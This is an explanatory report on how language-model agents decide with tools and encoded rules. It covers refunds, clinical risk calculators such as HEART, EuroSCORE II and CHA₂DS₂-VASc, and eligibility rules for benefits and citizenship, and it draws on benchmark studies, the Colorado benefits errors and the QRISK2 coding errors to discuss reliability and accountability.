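# Language-model agents that decide with tools and encoded rules: reliability and accountability

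## How a language-model agent decides with a tool, and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a system that runs such a model in a loop, in which the model can request that other software run, receive the result and continue. Organisations use these agents to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for an employee to sign. For example, a shop may use one to determine whether it owes a customer a refund, a clinic to determine whether a patient's risk of heart disease is high enough to treat, and a public office to determine whether a family qualifies for a benefit.

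In each case the organisation has a rule, and it has often already put that rule into software. A tool is a piece of software that the agent can call by name, and an encoded rule is a rule written as executable code. How far people can rely on the resulting decision, and who has to answer for it when it is wrong, depends on how the agent, tool and rule fit together. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary program that assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results.

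### One refund from start to finish

In an invented example, a shop gives refunds within 30 days for a change of mind and within 60 days for a fault. A customer buys headphones for £80, and they arrive on 2 September. On 6 October, 34 days later, she writes that the left side has gone silent and that she wants her money back. The shop's agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one checks whether a refund is due, and one pays it.

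The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a description of each tool. Each description gives the tool's name, a few lines on what it does, and a schema listing its arguments and the form each must take. The model first outputs a structured request to run the order lookup with a particular order number. It has no direct access to the shop's database. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

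The model then requests the refund test and supplies the order number, the date of the customer's message, and a reason, which the schema limits to "fault" or "change of mind". The test returns a short record showing that a refund of £80 is due. The model requests the payment tool, the harness pays the refund and returns a receipt number, and the model writes to the customer. The loop stops when the model's output contains no further request for the harness to carry out. A run can also stop without succeeding, since Anthropic lists a length limit and a refusal among the other reasons for stopping.

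The model never saw the code of the refund test. Tools built by Anthropic's customers make up the vast majority of Anthropic's tool traffic, and for these the model receives only the schema and whatever the code returned. If the programmer had typed 30 days instead of the policy's 60, the model would have received "refund not due" in the same format.

Some systems don't pass the tool's result directly to the model that plans. In one pattern that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a planning model hands the tool call to a separate module, which may be another language model, and works from the module's summary of the result.

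### Three places where the rule can sit

Instead of using the refund test, the shop could have given the agent its returns policy to read. The model itself would then have to count the days, find the clause on faults and notice any exception. A policy document can cover situations that nobody thought to program, and a manager can amend it without a programmer. But the model applies it afresh each time, so two runs on the same request can end differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, cites a benchmark of service tasks on which systems that sometimes succeeded were much less reliable when they had to succeed on every trial.

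When a rule is encoded in a tool, ordinary code does the counting. The model only has to supply the inputs and act on the output, but it can still make mistakes in both steps.

The rule can also sit in a guard, a check outside the model that inspects a proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The shop's guard might block any payment that does not follow a positive refund test, and send any payment above £200 to a manager. Structured calls make such checks practical. As Zhu and Cai explain, a typed call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and record the request. However, a guard inspects only proposed tool calls, and an agent that wrongly tells a customer "no" may never propose one. The shop would have to route refusals through a tool as well before a guard could inspect them.

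An organisation can use all three, and there are good reasons to, but it then has to keep three versions of one rule consistent. If the shop extends the fault period to 90 days in its policy document but doesn't update the code, its agent will promise refunds that its own tool rejects.

### Five sources of error

A decision of this kind can fail at five points. The rates in the table are invented and only illustrate how the failures add up.

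| Source of error | What it might look like in the refund case | Invented rate of getting it right |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The agent takes the delivery date from a different order | 0.97 |
| The choice of tool | It calls the test for exchanges, or answers without calling any test | 0.98 |
| The arguments | It enters "change of mind" although the customer reported a fault | 0.97 |
| The rule as encoded | The code omits the 60-day period for some goods | 0.99 |
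| The use of the result | The test returns "refund due" and the agent offers store credit | 0.98 |

If the errors are independent, the chance that a request gets through all five points without an error is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.895. More than one request in ten therefore goes wrong somewhere, even though no single step fails more than 3% of the time. Independence is assumed for convenience. The figure would rise to 0.97 if all the errors fell on the same few difficult requests, and drop to 0.89 if no two errors ever fell on the same request. Not every error changes the outcome. For example, a delivery date that is off by one day matters only to a customer near the limit.

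According to Anthropic, Claude decides when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description, so whoever writes the description influences the decision. Anthropic's documentation contrasts a good and a poor description of a tool that fetches share prices. The poor one is a single short sentence that doesn't make clear how the tool behaves or how to use it. If a shop's agent uses one tool to check refund requests and another to check warranty claims, vague descriptions could easily lead it to choose the wrong one.

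At the next step, a schema protects only against malformed arguments. If the agent misreads the customer's letter and wrongly enters "change of mind", the refund test will accept it because it is a permitted value. The result will then be wrong for that customer, even though the test computes it correctly from the value it received.

Agents recover fairly naturally from failures that come with an error message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag that lets the harness mark a result as an error. The standard remedy in van Duijn and colleagues is to show the model the message and let it reflect and retry, perhaps with corrected arguments or another tool. This remedy depends on a message, but a wrongly encoded rule produces a silent fault, a well-formed but wrong result with no error attached. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents accept such results.

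### The error that repeats

Suppose that the missing 60-day period affects only sale goods, and that one request in a hundred concerns a sale item with a fault in the second month. The 0.99 rate in the table is then an average over two groups, because the encoded rule never works for these customers and always works for the rest.

Rerunning the agent doesn't correct an error in deterministic code, because the code repeats the error every time. The customer with the sale headphones is refused on all three runs, and the agreement makes the refusal look correct. Rerunning does help with random mistakes. If an agent enters a wrong argument at random in 3 per cent of runs, the shop can run it three times and take the majority answer, which reduces the error rate to about 0.3 per cent. But some of the agent's other mistakes can also persist across runs, since a model may misread the same phrase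 every time, and a bad tool description can repeatedly misdirect the same kind of request.

Encoded rules went wrong at scale in Colorado years before language-model agents existed. The state launched a computer system for public benefits in September 2004. The law professor Danielle Citron recounts in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another turned down pregnant women because they were not in an approved facility. Newspapers reported the cancer patients' problem in May 2005, and the state corrected the rule in March 2007.

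A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), attributes the faulty rules in benefits systems mostly to mistake or inattention. Citron shows how such mistakes can happen. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, which in turn referred to others. A programmer could be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Citron adds that the people affected in Colorado could not readily tell whether the system had their facts wrong or the law wrong. This makes it hard to appeal, because someone who suspects a factual error will send in payslips, which cannot correct a wrongly coded rule.

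Faults outside the rule itself can repeat in the same way if they are in code. Many British general practitioners used QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, inside a records system from the company TPP. The country's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), announced that "code mapping errors" had produced scores that could be too high or too low. The formula itself was sound. According to Pulse, the errors arose when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record, and scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the data by hand got a correct score. In the terms used above, this was an error in the arguments, but a program made it, so it recurred for the same kinds of record for up to seven years. Digital Health (2016) reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected, though the MHRA judged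 the overall risk to them low.

An error of this type can at least be fixed for all future cases with a single correction. If the organisation has kept its records, it can also identify the people affected and contact them, as the doctors in the QRISK2 case were to do.

### Deciding and supporting a decision

The shop's agent made the decision itself and paid the refund. It could instead have stopped after the refund test and sent a clerk a recommendation. Zhu and Cai describe a range of authority that an agent can be given, from recommending an action, to taking reversible actions under approval, to directly changing something in the world. Many designs combine these levels through escalation, in which the agent handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person with authority to decide them. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend pausing for human confirmation before any high-stakes action,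 such as a financial transaction.

It is unclear how much protection human review adds. In Colorado, California and Texas, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the decisions that benefits computers proposed, yet vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence, and concludes that systems with a reviewer differ little in practice from systems without one. Her cases support only the narrower claim that review let many errors through. Without an unreviewed system for comparison, nobody can tell how many it stopped. Workers in Colorado did notice many faults, since they entered fictitious data to get round them, but they could not change the rules.

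The value of a review depends on what the reviewer receives and is allowed to change. A clerk who receives only "refund not due" can do little except agree. If the clerk also receives the delivery date, the reason entered and the clause applied, they can compare these with the customer's letter and overrule the result if the shop allows it.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

When a decision is wrong, people tend to ask who is accountable, but they mean different things by the word. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of the idea across disciplines, cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens usefully separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official,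 from accountability as a mechanism, through which someone can call that official to account. A customer who has been refused can challenge the decision only through the mechanism.

Its definition comes from an earlier article, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress for people. Bovens argues that without any possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information. Transparency is not enough for accountability either,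 because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. If the shop published the source code of its refund test, a customer could in principle find the missing 60 days, but publishing the code would not oblige anyone at the shop to reply to her.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the duty to see to a task, from backward-looking responsibility for a failure, which depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. Someone can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist even when nobody was at fault. In the refund case, the programmer who skipped a clause may deserve the blame, the shop may owe the £80, and the customer service manager may have to explain herself to an ombudsman.

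The survey lists four different remedies: redress, sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. The guarantee is especially important for an encoded rule, because compensating one customer does not change the code.

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in giving accounts, partly so that the system can learn from its failures. An agent can report which tools it called and what they returned, but it cannot reliably justify a result that a tool computed, because the model never had the tool's code. Any reason it offers beyond the tool's output is a guess, so the people who built the tool have to provide that justification.

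Those people are one of five parties involved. The model developer trains the language model and sometimes runs tools as well. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and certain code on its own servers. The tool supplier builds or maintains the tool, and this role can be split. In Colorado, state programmers wrote the tables of rules, while a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them and ran the system. The deployer, here the shop, uses the agent to deal with the people affected. It chooses the tools, writes or accepts their descriptions, and sets the guard. A human reviewer may approve or overrule the agent's decisions. With so many contributors, it can be hard to tell whose failure led to a wrong decision, which is known as the problem of many hands.

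The fifth party is the affected person, the only one who may not have agreed to the arrangement. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish affected people from the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent, and say that affected people need their own channels for receiving notice, contesting decisions and seeking remedies.

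## Agents that use clinical risk calculators

A clinical risk calculator uses a few facts about a patient to estimate the likelihood of an outcome, such as a heart attack or death after an operation. Doctors use the estimate when deciding whom to admit, treat or send home. Researchers work out the calculator's rule from the records of past patients and publish it. A doctor usually applies the rule by filling in a form on a website or in the records system, as British doctors did with QRISK2. An agent can instead call the calculator as a tool.

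### One score worked through

The HEART score estimates the risk of a major cardiac event in someone who comes to hospital with chest pain. It assigns 0, 1 or 2 points to each of the five items that give it its name: history, electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
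|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG | Normal | Non-specific changes | Marked changes typical of a starved heart muscle |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known disease of the arteries |
| Troponin | Normal | Up to three times the normal limit | More than three times the limit |

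A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 to 10 high risk. One invented patient is a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, a normal ECG and normal troponin. The doctor finds his account of the pain moderately suspicious. He gets one point each for that account, his age and his risk factors. His total of 3 is low risk, so he can probably go home. A colleague who found the same account highly suspicious would give him a total of 4, and the hospital would probably keep him for more tests.

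Adding the points and assigning the age band are trivial. Rating the history takes judgement, and two competent doctors may rate it differently. Counting risk factors is easy once someone has found them all in the record. If the troponin result is missing, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 5, and an agent that assumes a normal value will report low risk.

Other calculators need harder arithmetic. EuroSCORE II estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery with a logistic formula:

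p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Here each x is a fact about the patient and each β is a published weight. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had six models work out scores from hospital documents without a calculator. They then recomputed each total from the item values that the same model had reported. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a points score for stroke risk, the two totals matched more than 97% of the time for every model. For EuroSCORE II, they matched in at most 15.8% of cases for five of the six models. They matched much more often for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but some of its totals still did not follow from its own item values. A doctor who had to justify one of these mismatched totals to a patient could not trace where it came from.

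### Handing the sum to code

In a 2025 paper, Alex Goodell and colleagues at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, tested giving language models medical calculators to use. The team's short account, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, explains that most medical calculators are on web pages built for doctors, which the models could not operate. The team therefore built OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that models can call, and tested it on 48 different calculations.

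*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) reports that, with task-specific calculators, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. The calculators also worked better than letting the model look up reference texts or letting it write and run its own code. A model that can run code has no trouble with arithmetic, so its remaining disadvantage suggests that models were also getting the formulas wrong.

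These results are for older models, and newer ones have higher baseline scores. The usual benchmark is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar et al., 2024), which contains more than 1,000 test cases drawn from 55 calculators. Each case has a patient note, a question and a reference answer, and the model normally has to recall the formula.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, supplied the formula in the prompt instead. This raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, from 51.9% to 81.5%. He then gave GPT-5.2, with search and tools switched on, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong even with extra guidance, and it solved 140 of them. From this he estimates that GPT-5.2 would score 95% to 97% on the whole test, assuming it would also solve every case the weaker model solved, which he did not check. GLM-4.6V had access to code throughout, so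 its starting score may already include some help with the arithmetic. But adding the rule alone raised its score by nearly 30 points, and a calculator tool supplies both the rule and the arithmetic.

A model can reach the correct final number through faulty steps. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades the choice of formula, the extraction of facts and the arithmetic separately. In Krohn-Grimberghe's summary of published results, GPT-4o's score falls from 62.7% to 43.6% under this kind of grading. The drop may be partly because MedCalc-Bench accepts any answer within 5% of the reference for equation-based calculators, so small errors can pass.

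### Errors in the answer key

The reference answers in MedCalc-Bench themselves come from language models and encoded rules. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and Python scripts computed the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the 1,047 test cases of the first edition and concluded that at least 27% of the answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note (*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, 2025).

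Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through each case five times, with web search and code but without the original answer, and a new answer was kept when at least four runs agreed or nearly agreed. Physicians then independently solved 50 of the most disputed cases. Their results agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time. These percentages apply only to cases chosen because the two answer keys disagreed. They also show that the new key is far from perfect. As the paper acknowledges, five runs of one model can share a misreading.

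The errors arose at several of the same steps where an agent can fail. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. In a third, the calculation applied a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. A careful agent should have declined to answer that last question, but it would have been marked wrong under the original answer key.

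Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code of all 55 calculators and found more than 20 faults. One was in how the HEART score handled known arterial disease, which earns two points by itself. Another was in the Charlson index, which scores how ill a patient is with other diseases. A programmer had typed "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so every patient with liver disease lost the points for it without warning. He was the only author and used language models for much of the checking, but anyone can check a typing error like this in the code.

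The wrong answers in the original key made good models look worse than they were. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models of February 2026 against both keys. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% on the original key, about 16 to 23 points lower than on the corrected one. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, since a language model also wrote most of that key. Wrong answers also damage training. When the same team trained two copies of a small model, one to match the original key and the other to match the corrected key, the first scored 13.5 points lower on the physicians' 50 cases.

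### Calculators that a language model wrote

People wrote and checked the OpenMedCalc tools by hand, which limits how many there can be. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes its own calculators. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 339,952 articles about risk scores. GPT-3.5 picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new score. GPT-4 turned these into 24,190 draft calculators, each with a Python function, a description of eligible patients and a guide to reading the result. GPT-4 then checked each draft against its source on six questions, such as whether the risk bands matched exactly, and kept the 2,164 that passed all six. The system worked only from abstracts, so it could not use a weight or an exception that appeared only in the body of an article.

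Three annotators examined 100 of the finished calculators, the 50 most cited and 50 chosen at random from the rest. They judged the computing logic correct in 87.6% and the guide to interpretation correct in 89.0%. The team also ran five sets of invented patient values through each calculator and compared the results with hand calculations; 8.4% did not match. People wrote 100 harder sets for ten of the calculators, including patients close to a decision boundary, and 16% of these failed. Failures near a boundary matter most because a single point can change the treatment.

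If 87.6% of the sampled calculators have correct logic, roughly one in eight has faulty logic, which would be about 270 of the 2,164 if the sample were typical. This does not mean that one patient in eight gets a wrong score. Jin and colleagues report that the most common fault was a missing function, and a calculator that cannot run at least fails visibly. A wrong weight produces no error message, so the agent may not notice it.

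The system also applied an average of 4.6 calculators per patient when the team ran it on 9,822 hospital admission notes. If a patient's notes went through five calculators drawn at random, the chance that all five had correct logic would be 0.876⁵, or about 0.52.

A hospital that adopted such a library would be relying mostly on code that no person had read, since the annotators checked 100 of the 2,164 calculators. Each calculator comes with its source article, so a doctor could compare the two, but few would have time to do so for every score in a busy clinic. Jin and colleagues call for further evaluation before anyone uses the system in practice.

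RiskQA tests the whole process with 350 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Each question describes a patient but does not include the name of the calculator that applies. GPT-4 answered 87.7% correctly with the library and 40.9% when reasoning without tools. The older GPT-3.5 answered 54.6% correctly with the library, which was more than GPT-4 without tools.

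The gap is real, but two features of the test widen it. The questions came only from calculators that the annotators had already found correct, so faulty ones could not lower the score. If every calculator with faulty logic gave a wrong answer, accuracy across the whole library would be nearer 77% (0.877 × 0.876). The team also found no online version of 96% of the randomly sampled calculators, so unaided GPT-4 often had to answer from memory about rules that probably appeared rarely in its training data.

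### Choosing a score that fits the patient

A calculator's output does not show whether the agent chose the right calculator. For each RiskQA question, a search program shortlisted ten calculators and the language model chose among them. GPT-4 chose the intended one 82.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 66.3%. The search program's first suggestion was right 72.3% of the time, so GPT-3.5 would have chosen correctly more often by always accepting it. GPT-4 gave the right final answer more often than it found the right calculator, so some correct answers came from another calculator or from a lucky guess among the multiple-choice options, which a hospital note does not provide.

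Choosing the right calculator is hard for people too. In one study, language models did not outperform medical trainees at recommending a calculator for a clinical scenario. About half of the best models' mistakes were failures of comprehension, and only 7% came from not knowing the calculators. A larger library of calculators would do little to reduce the comprehension errors.

A calculator must also suit the patient. Its risk bands describe what happened to the patients in the original study, so they may mislead for someone unlike them. Jin and colleagues checked AgentMD's calculator use on 698 real notes from the emergency department of Yale Medicine, with 16 calculators that physicians had selected. For each calculator, two physicians reviewed the five patients whom AgentMD ranked at highest risk. The physicians judged 80.6% of the patients eligible for the calculator and 10.6% ineligible.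 Where the patient was at least partly eligible, they rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct.

That is well below the RiskQA result, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to missing values. When a fact was missing, AgentMD should have given a range from the best case to the worst. For HEART and a rule about neck injuries, it made wrong assumptions instead, and these were the only two calculators to score below 60% overall. The physicians also saw only the highest-ranked patients, so they could catch scores that were too high but not patients whom the system had wrongly placed at low risk.

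### Scores from real hospital documents

Roeschl and colleagues chose three scores in advance instead of letting the agent choose. These were CHA₂DS₂-VASc, EuroSCORE II and HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of major bleeding. Their study, from a heart hospital in Berlin, covers 179 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) and 76 with a severely narrowed aortic valve. To set the reference, two cardiologists independently read the documents without seeing the treating doctors' recorded scores, and a third settled their disagreements.

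The team compared three ways of using the same six models. In the first, the model read the documents and produced the score unaided. In the second, it answered a short question about each item with the help of passages retrieved from the medical literature, and code computed the score. In the third, called the pipeline, code also computed the score, but experts had written detailed instructions for each item. For example, they told the model to infer diabetes from a recent blood test even if no doctor had recorded the diagnosis. Neither of the last two is an agent in the full sense, because the harness decided what to ask and when to calculate.

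The study uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement on the score bands that matter for treatment, such as a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score of 2 or more. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

| How the score was produced | Mean agreement with the reference (alpha) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
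| Model unaided | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved literature, code computes | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model with expert instructions, code computes | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians' recorded scores | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The error column is only a rough guide because it averages over scores in different units, points for two of them and percentages for EuroSCORE II. The agreement column is more informative. Agreement doubled from the second method to the third, although both finished with the same kind of code. The code removed calculation errors from both, so the remaining difference came from how well the models extracted the facts.

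The HAS-BLED score gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160. Unaided models often gave the point to patients whose pressure was well controlled, because doctors ordinarily still describe such patients as having hypertension. A calculator would have accepted the wrong entry. Small improvements per item add up. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, average accuracy per item rose from 91.7% for unaided models to 97.4% in the pipeline. If errors on the score's seven items were independent, this would raise the chance of getting all seven right from about 55% to 83%.

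The comparison with physicians needs more caution than the paper's title suggests. The recorded scores came from busy clinics, and some may have been copied from earlier visits. Doctors had recorded HAS-BLED for only 20.1% of the atrial fibrillation patients. The reviewers also worked from the same documents as the pipeline and used a form that spelled out each definition, which the treating doctors did not have to use. Roeschl and colleagues think it unlikely that the doctors knew things that were not in the file, because extra risk factors would have raised their scores and the recorded scores were on average too low. The pipeline beat routine record-keeping at one hospital, but nobody has shown that it beats a cardiologist who calculates the score carefully.

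The differences could affect treatment. Among 142 patients with a recorded CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the pipeline running on the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who should have been recommended blood thinners and two whose treatment should have been reviewed. The pipeline and the doctors both missed two others who needed the drugs. Because the pipeline records a value for every item in the score, a doctor can check the deciding one before changing a prescription.

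Calculators largely prevent computation errors, provided that someone has checked the code. The agent must still choose the score, find the facts and judge whether the patient resembles the people in the original study. Expert instructions helped the agent find the facts a great deal, but helped less with items that call for interpretation. The pipeline was weakest on items such as NYHA class, a four-step grade of how far heart failure limits a patient's daily activity. The cardiologists who set the reference also disagreed most on those items.

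## Agents that determine eligibility for benefits and citizenship

An eligibility rule, like a risk score, turns facts about a person into a result, but it comes from legislation instead of the records of past patients. A risk score adds up points, while a statute typically sets a requirement, exempts some people from it, and then withdraws the exemption from some of those people. The American food-stamp limit that Citron described has exceptions to exceptions of this kind.

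### Legislation as executable code

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a translation of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. "Rules as code" is the practice of publishing or maintaining legislation as executable code, ideally from the drafting stage. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report in *Confidently Wrong* that institutions have adopted the practice more widely since 2020, and that the governments of New Zealand, France and Germany have backed such projects.

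OpenFisca, a free software engine that began in France in 2011, lets users write tax and benefit rules in Python. Each quantity, such as a family's housing benefit for one month, has a formula. The amounts and thresholds are kept in separate files with the dates on which they applied, so the same formula can compute a family's entitlement for 2019 or for this year. When a threshold rises, someone adds a line to a file without changing the formula. An agent could use such an engine as a tool, entering the facts about a family and getting back the amount.

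A short invented citizenship rule shows what the encoding involves: "An applicant must have passed the language test. This does not apply to an applicant aged 65 or over, unless the applicant has lived in the country for less than five years." In code, it takes two lines:

```
exempt = (age >= 65) and not (years_resident < 5)
meets_requirement = passed_test or exempt
```

Rosa is 70, has lived in the country for twelve years and has not taken the test. She meets the requirement because she is old enough for the exemption and has lived there long enough to keep it. Viktor is also 70 and has not taken the test, but he arrived three years ago, so he loses the exemption and does not meet the requirement.

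If the programmer forgets the residence requirement, the code still gives the right answer for Rosa but wrongly finds Viktor eligible. Tests without a case like Viktor's would not expose the mistake. The programmer also has to settle questions the text leaves open, such as whether the five years end on the date of application or the date of the decision.

### Models that read the rule

Simpson and colleagues tested how well language models apply layered rules given as text. Each model received the rules and a list of facts about an applicant, and answered whether the applicant qualified. The 225 cases covered four sets of rules. Two are real requirements for British citizenship (the Life in the UK test and the English-language requirement), and an immigration solicitor wrote the cases for them. The other two are an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews and an invented insurance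 clause modelled on London market wordings.

Under the spacecraft statute, a crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Anyone aged 60 or over is exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt on any mission. If A is the basic requirement, B the age exemption, C an orbital mission and D the 1,000 hours, an applicant passes this part of the statute when the following is true:

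A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence fails conditions A and B but satisfies D, and so passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both refused this applicant in all three runs. The insurance clause is more deeply nested, with a basic exclusion that five further provisions modify in turn.

The team tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A dash in the table means the model was not tested on that set.

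| Model | English language | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April 2026 | Insurance, March 2026 | Insurance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | – | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 89.7% | 98.5% | – | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.2% | 88.2% | – | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 75.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.8% | 45.8% | – | – | – |
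| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 79.3% | 87.8% |

The eighth model, GPT-5.3, was tested on only 11 of the insurance cases and got seven right. GPT-5-nano took a shorter version of the spacecraft test, and the April insurance test added 16 cases. All four models that took the life-in-the-UK test scored 100%, but that rule requires only that at least one of several conditions hold.

The strongest models had no trouble with the real citizenship requirements, while the cheapest one wrongly refused 22 of 43 applicants on the English-language requirement. It gave the same answer in all three runs for 40 of the 43, so a majority vote would have corrected few of these errors.

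Scores did not always fall as exceptions became more deeply nested. In April, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the insurance clause than on the spacecraft statute, which has fewer layers of exceptions. The benchmark contains only one set of rules at each depth, so the effect of depth could easily be confused with the effect of wording or subject.

Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft cases in March, and when the team ran each of them ten times, it got all 70 attempts wrong. The team then told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped to 64.7%. Amending a policy document to stop one kind of error can evidently cause another.

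By April, with the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 failed only one of the 68 spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues attribute such shifts to unannounced changes in the models, and argue that a deployer cannot rely on an accuracy figure from a few weeks earlier. That is plausible, though the team had previously corrected one result and withdrawn another because of problems in its own test set-up.

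### A perfect score against its own rules

The paper compares the models with a product called the Aethis Eligibility Module. A language model drafts rules from legislation, and specialists write test cases that the draft must pass. Software then compiles the rules into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Some companies apply similar solvers to their own policies.

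The module got all 225 cases right, but this was almost guaranteed because the benchmark used the same reference rules to run the module and to define the correct answers. Suppose the author of the rules had forgotten that orbital missions cancel the age exemption. The module would then have wrongly approved a 62-year-old with 300 flight hours for an orbital mission and still scored 100%, while a language model that read the statute correctly would have been marked wrong on that case.

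Simpson and colleagues checked the answers to the English-language cases by hand against official guidance. For the insurance clause, however, an author who is not a lawyer wrote both the cases and the expected outcomes, and no insurance specialist validated them. The team claims only that the module executes rules as written, and says that a wrongly formalised rule will produce wrong decisions every time.

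The team also ran the module on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, which is a better test because the answers come from outside the team. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text and the compiled rules produced the answer, which was right in 900 cases (94.8%). Sonnet 4.6 working alone got 871 right and Opus 4.7 got 879.

The module's clear advantage came mostly from tasks that combine several conditions. On the hearsay rule of evidence, it got 45 of 47 cases right, compared with 35 for Sonnet alone. But the team had picked three such tasks because they suited the module, and had seen the test cases while tuning it. On six tasks drawn at random, mostly about classifying a single clause, the module led Sonnet by about one percentage point and Opus by one and a half, and neither lead was statistically significant. The 49 errors include both misread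 facts and faults in the encoded rules, so there is no separate error rate for the encoding. All three authors work for the company that develops the module.

### Agents that write the rule themselves

With a rules engine such as OpenFisca, people can check an encoded rule once and use it for every applicant. Researchers have also tested agents that themselves turn the written requirements into code.

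*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark built from 82 public programmes in New York City, ranging from tax credits to a subsidy for air conditioners. A language model plays a member of an invented household and answers the agent's questions from a written profile. The agent asks one question at a time, then states which programmes the household qualifies for. People wrote the code that supplies the correct answers, but the agent receives only the requirements in plain English, so encoding a requirement wrongly can lower its score.

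Their own agent, ProADA, works as follows:

1. Before the conversation, GPT-4o writes a Python function for each programme.
2. The harness runs the function with no facts about the household, and the function stops at the first fact it needs, such as whether anyone has been in foster care.
3. A language model puts this to the household as a question, converts the reply into one of the permitted values and stores it.
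4. The function runs again and stops at the next missing fact, until it returns a result.

The code thus determines which question comes next, and it skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

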